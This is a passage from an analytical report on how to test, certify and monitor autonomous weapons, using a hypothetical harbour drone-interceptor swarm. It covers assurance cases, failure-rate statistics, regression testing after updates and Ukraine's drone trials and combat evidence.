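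For the main claim, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that a system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks". Most of them work in the Pentagon's AI office. In the harbour, the claim could be that the swarm, with a trained operator watching, defends the port in the stated conditions without unacceptable risk to anyone else. It might rest on six sub-claims:

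| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm wrongly selects at most 1 in 1,000 harmless craft in each condition | 2,995 clean encounters in each condition | The recordings show the same days or drones as the training data |
| It selects at least 95 in 100 attack drones in time | Staged approaches and the hostile team's attacks | The enemy has a fourth type of drone |
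| The operator stops nine in ten wrong selections | 29 staged errors, all stopped | The staged errors were easier to spot than the software's real ones |
| All twelve interceptors obey a stop order within 2 seconds, 99% of the time | 299 clean orders to the whole swarm | The radio links never dropped out during the test |
| Every intruder gets a pursuer | Simulations and flights with both makers' interceptors | One maker has since changed how its interceptors claim targets |
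| The test conditions match the port | A year of traffic and weather records | A new ferry route has changed the traffic |

Reviewers should spend most of their time on the last column. If the staged errors were too easy to spot, testers can show operators real mistakes the software made instead. If testers cannot resolve a doubt, they can narrow the claim, for example by excluding hazy conditions.

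Putting all the evidence in one argument also reveals gaps between specialists' checks. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses. Neither group checks whether a deceptive sensor input could make the robot move dangerously.

The guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to calculate. If testers had 95% confidence in each of the six harbour sub-claims, their confidence that all six were true could be as low as 70%. To raise that to 95%, they would need about 99.2% confidence in each sub-claim. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 477 trials without a failure, instead of 299. Some sub-claims, such as the claim that the test matches the port, have no natural percentage.

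An assurance case can also be one-sided, because its writers usually want approval, so the port should pay someone outside the programme to add doubts to the list.

### Approving some tasks and not others

The evidence may be good enough for some uses of the swarm but not for others. Task-based certification approves a system only for the tasks and conditions in which it has proved itself, and extends the approval as evidence accumulates. The guidebook compares this to the way people earn qualifications during training. The harbour swarm's first certificate might look like this:

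| Task | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol and track | All stated conditions | Approved |
| Attack a target that the operator has confirmed | All stated conditions | Approved |
| Select and attack without confirmation | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, working links | Approved |
| Select and attack without confirmation | Night, haze or jamming | Withheld |

A limited certificate would let the port use the swarm in clear weather while testers collect enough encounters in haze, which takes three years or more.

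An attacker who learned about the certificate would attack in haze, when the operator has to confirm every target. Testers therefore need to measure how well the swarm defends the port in that slower mode, including when six attack drones arrive together. They should also test the change of mode during a pursuit. If visibility falls from 6 kilometres to 3, something has to measure the drop, and the interceptor has to wait for confirmation. The Department of Defense directive obliges commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and certification, so they need this measurement to stay within the certificate's visibility limit.

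### Tracking failures and estimating harm

Approving officials also need to know whether the swarm is improving fast enough. The guidebook recommends counting major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, then plotting each over time in what engineers call a growth curve.

Suppose the harbour swarm has 20 major failures in its first 100 flight hours and 20 more in the next 300. One curve that fits both points is:

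failures so far = 2 × √(flight hours)

The slope of the curve gives the current failure rate. After 400 flight hours, the swarm is failing once every 20 hours, although the average since the start is once every 10. If the trend continues, it will take a total of 10,000 flight hours to reach one failure every 100 hours. A manager would probably redesign something instead of continuing to fly the swarm and fix failures as they occur.

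The prediction's accuracy depends on the choice of curve, and most such models ignore changes in the surroundings. If testers flew the swarm in haze in spring and in clear air in summer, the curve would show improvement even if the swarm itself had not improved.

Kapusta and colleagues use the standard definition of risk, which combines the probability of a mishap with its severity. At one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters, the harbour swarm would make about 1.8 wrong attacks a year. If one in 20 of these dropped wreckage on people, such an accident would happen about once every 11 years. Forbidding attacks above the ferry terminal could make these accidents rarer even if recognition didn't improve, but it would also give attackers a safer route.

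### Three possible pass marks

The same results can pass or fail depending on what the official compares them with. Suppose the swarm stops 95% of attack drones and makes 1.8 wrong attacks a year:

| Pass mark | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than a trained crew | A crew with remotely controlled guns stops 60% and makes four wrong attacks a year | Pass |
| Fixed risk limit | At most one wrong attack a year | Fail |
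| Better than the available alternative | The port's jammers stop 40% and bring down two harmless drones a year | Pass |

Comparing a swarm with a human crew favours the swarm wherever people are weakest, such as in decisions they must make in seconds. The guidebook recommends human performance as a benchmark but warns that suitable standards may not exist. Testers would have to measure the crew too, which could take thousands more encounters, and a poorly trained crew would make the swarm look good. Even if the error rates are equal, ten swarms with the same software might make the same mistake on the same day, which crews in ten ports would rarely do.

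A fixed limit favours bystanders and lets a buyer compare makers directly, but it can keep out a swarm that is safer than the port's current defences, as in the table.

Judging a swarm against the existing defence favours faster deployment, which matters most in wartime. But the worse that defence is, the lower the standard the swarm has to meet. At a port with no defence, almost any swarm that stopped a few attack drones could pass.

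Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of risk. Their framework requires developers to define the criteria by which others express their confidence in the system. For a weapon, the final say should not go to developers, because they benefit from approval, or to testers, because their job is to measure. It should probably go to an official who is responsible for both the port's defence and the people in it, with advice from lawyers and the civilian port authority.

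That official could set a fixed limit on harm to bystanders and require the swarm to defend the port better than the current defences do. The official should publish the limit, or at least record it, before seeing any results. If an emergency justifies a looser limit, that limit should have an expiry date.

### When a weapon is too unpredictable to test

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would not accept some autonomous weapons, whatever their test results. Its position paper (ICRC, 2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and on those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon can be unpredictable by design or become so during use.

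Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the count midway through the UN review conference in November. But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For now, national reviewers must decide which weapons are too unpredictable.

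The objection is strong for a weapon that may search a whole region for days and choose its own targets. Nobody can list the situations it will meet, so nobody can tell whether the trials represent them, and more trials would not help. If engineers also cannot explain the weapon's decisions, they have little basis for predicting what it would do in a slightly different case.

Commanders can limit the situations a weapon faces. The harbour interceptors may attack only three types of drone, only inside a circle that testers can watch for months, and only while an operator can stop the interceptors. Increasing the circle's radius from 5 kilometres to 50 would make its area 100 times larger and bring in roads, airfields and traffic that the testers had never recorded.

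The International Committee of the Red Cross partly agrees with this reply. One of its experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, and its position paper proposes limits on target types, duration, scale and area for those it would allow. The two sides still disagree about whether limits can make a weapon acceptable when nobody can explain how its software works.

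They probably can for the harbour's recognition software, because testers can sample the traffic inside the circle and measure the errors directly. Limits help much less when the weapon searches widely, changes its own behaviour in use, or reacts to an enemy swarm that is reacting to it. Two swarms could behave unpredictably even inside a small circle. The limits could also fail, for example if a false satellite position led the weapon outside its permitted area.

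Limits are least effective for weapons that target people. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that such weapons could attack wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. A fighter becomes protected at the moment of surrender and may signal surrender in ways that no test set includes. According to an August JURIST report, an ICRC expert also objected that these weapons reduce human life to data and sensor readings, a concern that a lower error rate would not address.

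### Which changes need which tests

An approved swarm will not stay the same for long. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to see whether anything that worked has broken. For some changes, that is enough:

| Change to the harbour swarm | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Flight logs take up less space | Automated regression tests, including a check of decision times |
| A new layout for the operator's screen | Regression tests and new trials with operators and staged errors |
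| Retrained recognition software | Regression tests, the independent test set in every condition, and some live flights |
| Returning interceptors may attack | Tests of the new behaviour, and possibly a new operational test of the whole swarm |
| The swarm may hunt launch boats at sea | New operational tests and senior approval, because this is no longer local defence |

The Department of Defense directive calls for automated tools whenever feasible and requires the tests to identify any new operating states, which catches any that a programmer has created by accident.

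Code isolation can reduce the amount of retesting. Engineers keep safety-critical software separate from the rest, so that a change to the rest needs only limited tests. The guidebook warns that this costs more at the start and works fully only if the whole system is modular. The separation can also be incomplete, for example if the logging program and the decision software share a processor.

Engineers cannot isolate a change inside a neural network in this way, because retraining can alter its answer to any image. According to the Department of Defense manual, training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. Even if a maker retrains a model after adding only 200 pictures of a new attack drone, testers need to treat the result as a new model and check the old drone types and all the harmless craft again.

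A good set of regression tests includes every known failure, such as the stop order lost in a radio gap of 3 to 5 seconds, and a random sample of cases that the old version passed. Testers should compare the old and new versions case by case, as with compressed models.

### How much old evidence still counts

Suppose the interceptors obeyed 299 stop orders without a failure, and the maker then updates the software. Ignoring the old trials would waste evidence if the change was small. Counting them in full would assume that the change made no difference. One compromise is to give the old trials a weight. At half weight, they count as 149.5 trials, so about 150 new clean trials restore the claim that the failure rate is below 1%:

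299 × 0.5 + 150 ≈ 299

The weight is a judgement, and it matters a lot. The last column below gives the chance that a bad update, which ignores 3% of stop orders, would pass:

| Weight of old trials | New clean trials needed | Chance that the bad update passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 225 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 40% |

On their own, 150 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%. Any stronger claim depends on how similar the two versions are. Testers can check this by running both on the same simulated cases and examining every difference. They should decide how much weight to give the earlier version's results before the new trials start, and preferably before the maker tells them how many trials the schedule allows.

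If one of the new trials fails, the required total rises to 473, and the testers need about 324 new trials instead of 150. If each update halves the value of all earlier evidence, the port needs about 150 trials without a failure after every update. Monthly updates would require about 1,800 trials a year for this one requirement.

### Mixed versions and learning in use

Two software versions can each pass every test alone and still conflict when they fly in the same swarm. Suppose the old software renews its claim to a target every 2 seconds and treats a claim as abandoned after 3 seconds without renewal. To save radio capacity, the new software renews every 4 seconds and treats a claim as abandoned after 4.5. Interceptors with the old software would keep taking over targets that updated ones are still pursuing.

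The port cannot easily avoid mixing versions during an update. It needs eight of its twelve interceptors in the air to cover the edge of the circle, so it can update only four at a time. When the second group lands, four of the eight still flying have the new software and four have the old. The port could accept a gap in coverage, test the mixed swarm, or load the new version beside the old one on every interceptor and switch all twelve at once when no intruder is near. Keeping both versions on board would also make it easier to switch back, and the Department of Defense manual requires testers to support ways to return to earlier versions or safer modes.

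Software that learns during use becomes a new version whenever it changes. If twelve interceptors learned separately for a week, the port would have twelve untested versions. An enemy could also influence what they learned, perhaps by repeatedly flying attack drones along the police drones' route without attacking. Kapusta and colleagues recommend monitoring, periodic retesting and careful control of versions. For target selection, it is safer to switch learning off in flight, collect the data, retrain at base and test the result before installing it.

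### Watching the swarm on duty

Performance can also get worse without any change to the software, because the surroundings change. For example, a popular new survey drone might resemble an attack drone, or salt might build up on a camera lens. Engineers call a change in the incoming data "data drift". The manual requires timely detection of data drift and a plan that states what will trigger new operational tests.

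At the permitted limit, the harbour swarm makes about 1.5 wrong selections a month. The port might order new tests whenever it counts five or more in a month. A swarm exactly at the limit would trigger needless tests in about one year in five. If the true rate tripled, the port would have a roughly even chance of detecting the increase in the first month. A lower threshold would detect the increase sooner but cause more needless tests.

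This count cannot reveal missed attackers, because real raids are rare. To find those misses, the port would need to send unarmed target drones towards the swarm every few weeks without warning the operators. It should also investigate every stop order, since a rise in stops could mean that the software has got worse or that a new operator is more cautious.

### What Ukraine's tests and combat results prove

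Ukraine has had to shorten this process. Its military says that battlefield technology changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. *Ukraine’s soldiers cracked problem US chased for 30 years* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that an air-dropped ground robot went from idea to combat in ten days. In that time, the harbour's ordinary traffic would supply only 500 encounters, enough to support an error rate below 0.6% if none went wrong.

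Ukraine runs formal tests. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes a comparison of automatic guidance systems from seven companies, run with Brave1, the state's defence innovation cluster. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their systems for purchase. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that this was the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario.

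This was a real test, with a common task, a pass mark and a published failure, but it was very short. A system that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. If all seven were that poor, there would be only about a 6% chance of six or more passing, so the group is probably better than that. But for any one system, two hits in three attempts are only enough evidence for a hit rate above 14%.

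The published scenario also had no harmless vehicles to avoid. The ministry says a human still decides on each strike, so the drones would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. The test therefore measured whether they could follow and hit a vehicle, which is much less than the harbour swarm has to do. The ministry does not explain in its announcement how much retesting a company must do after it updates an approved system.

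Combat then supplies much of the remaining evidence. Militarnyi's *ROBONEERS' BULLDOG Drone Completes First Combat Trials with the 23rd Brigade* (2026) describes how makers send drones to brigades for combat trials. Korabelov.info's *Next-generation Ukrainian FPV drones strike targets at 25 km despite electronic warfare* reports that 80% of funding goes to battle-tested designs. Russia may be using combat similarly. Analysts cited in Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) warn that Russia's recent daytime drone attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

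Combat can show that a drone works at least sometimes against real jamming and an adapting enemy, conditions that no test range fully reproduces. It can also reveal failures that testers didn't anticipate. But combat results are much weaker evidence of how often a drone succeeds. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but the increase could come from better guidance, more drones, or both.

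The hit rate is harder to estimate when contact with drones is lost. Suppose a brigade launches 1,000 drones and confirms 300 hits and 100 misses, but loses contact with the other 600. Counting only the confirmed results gives a hit rate of 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all the lost drones missed, to 90%, if they all hit. Soldiers also choose their targets and when to launch, so the results may come mostly from easy targets.

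Wrong strikes are even harder to count, because the attacker often cannot reach the place to see what the drone hit. If a combat record shows no known civilian casualties, there may have been none, or nobody may have looked. The record also mixes results from different software versions, unless the makers logged which version each drone carried.

The harbour testers could still learn a lot from combat by copying the jamming and attack routes that defeated other interceptors and adding recordings of real attack drones to their test sets. If a maker offered combat results as proof that its interceptors spare harmless craft, the testers should ask how many harmless craft came within range and who checked what happened to them.
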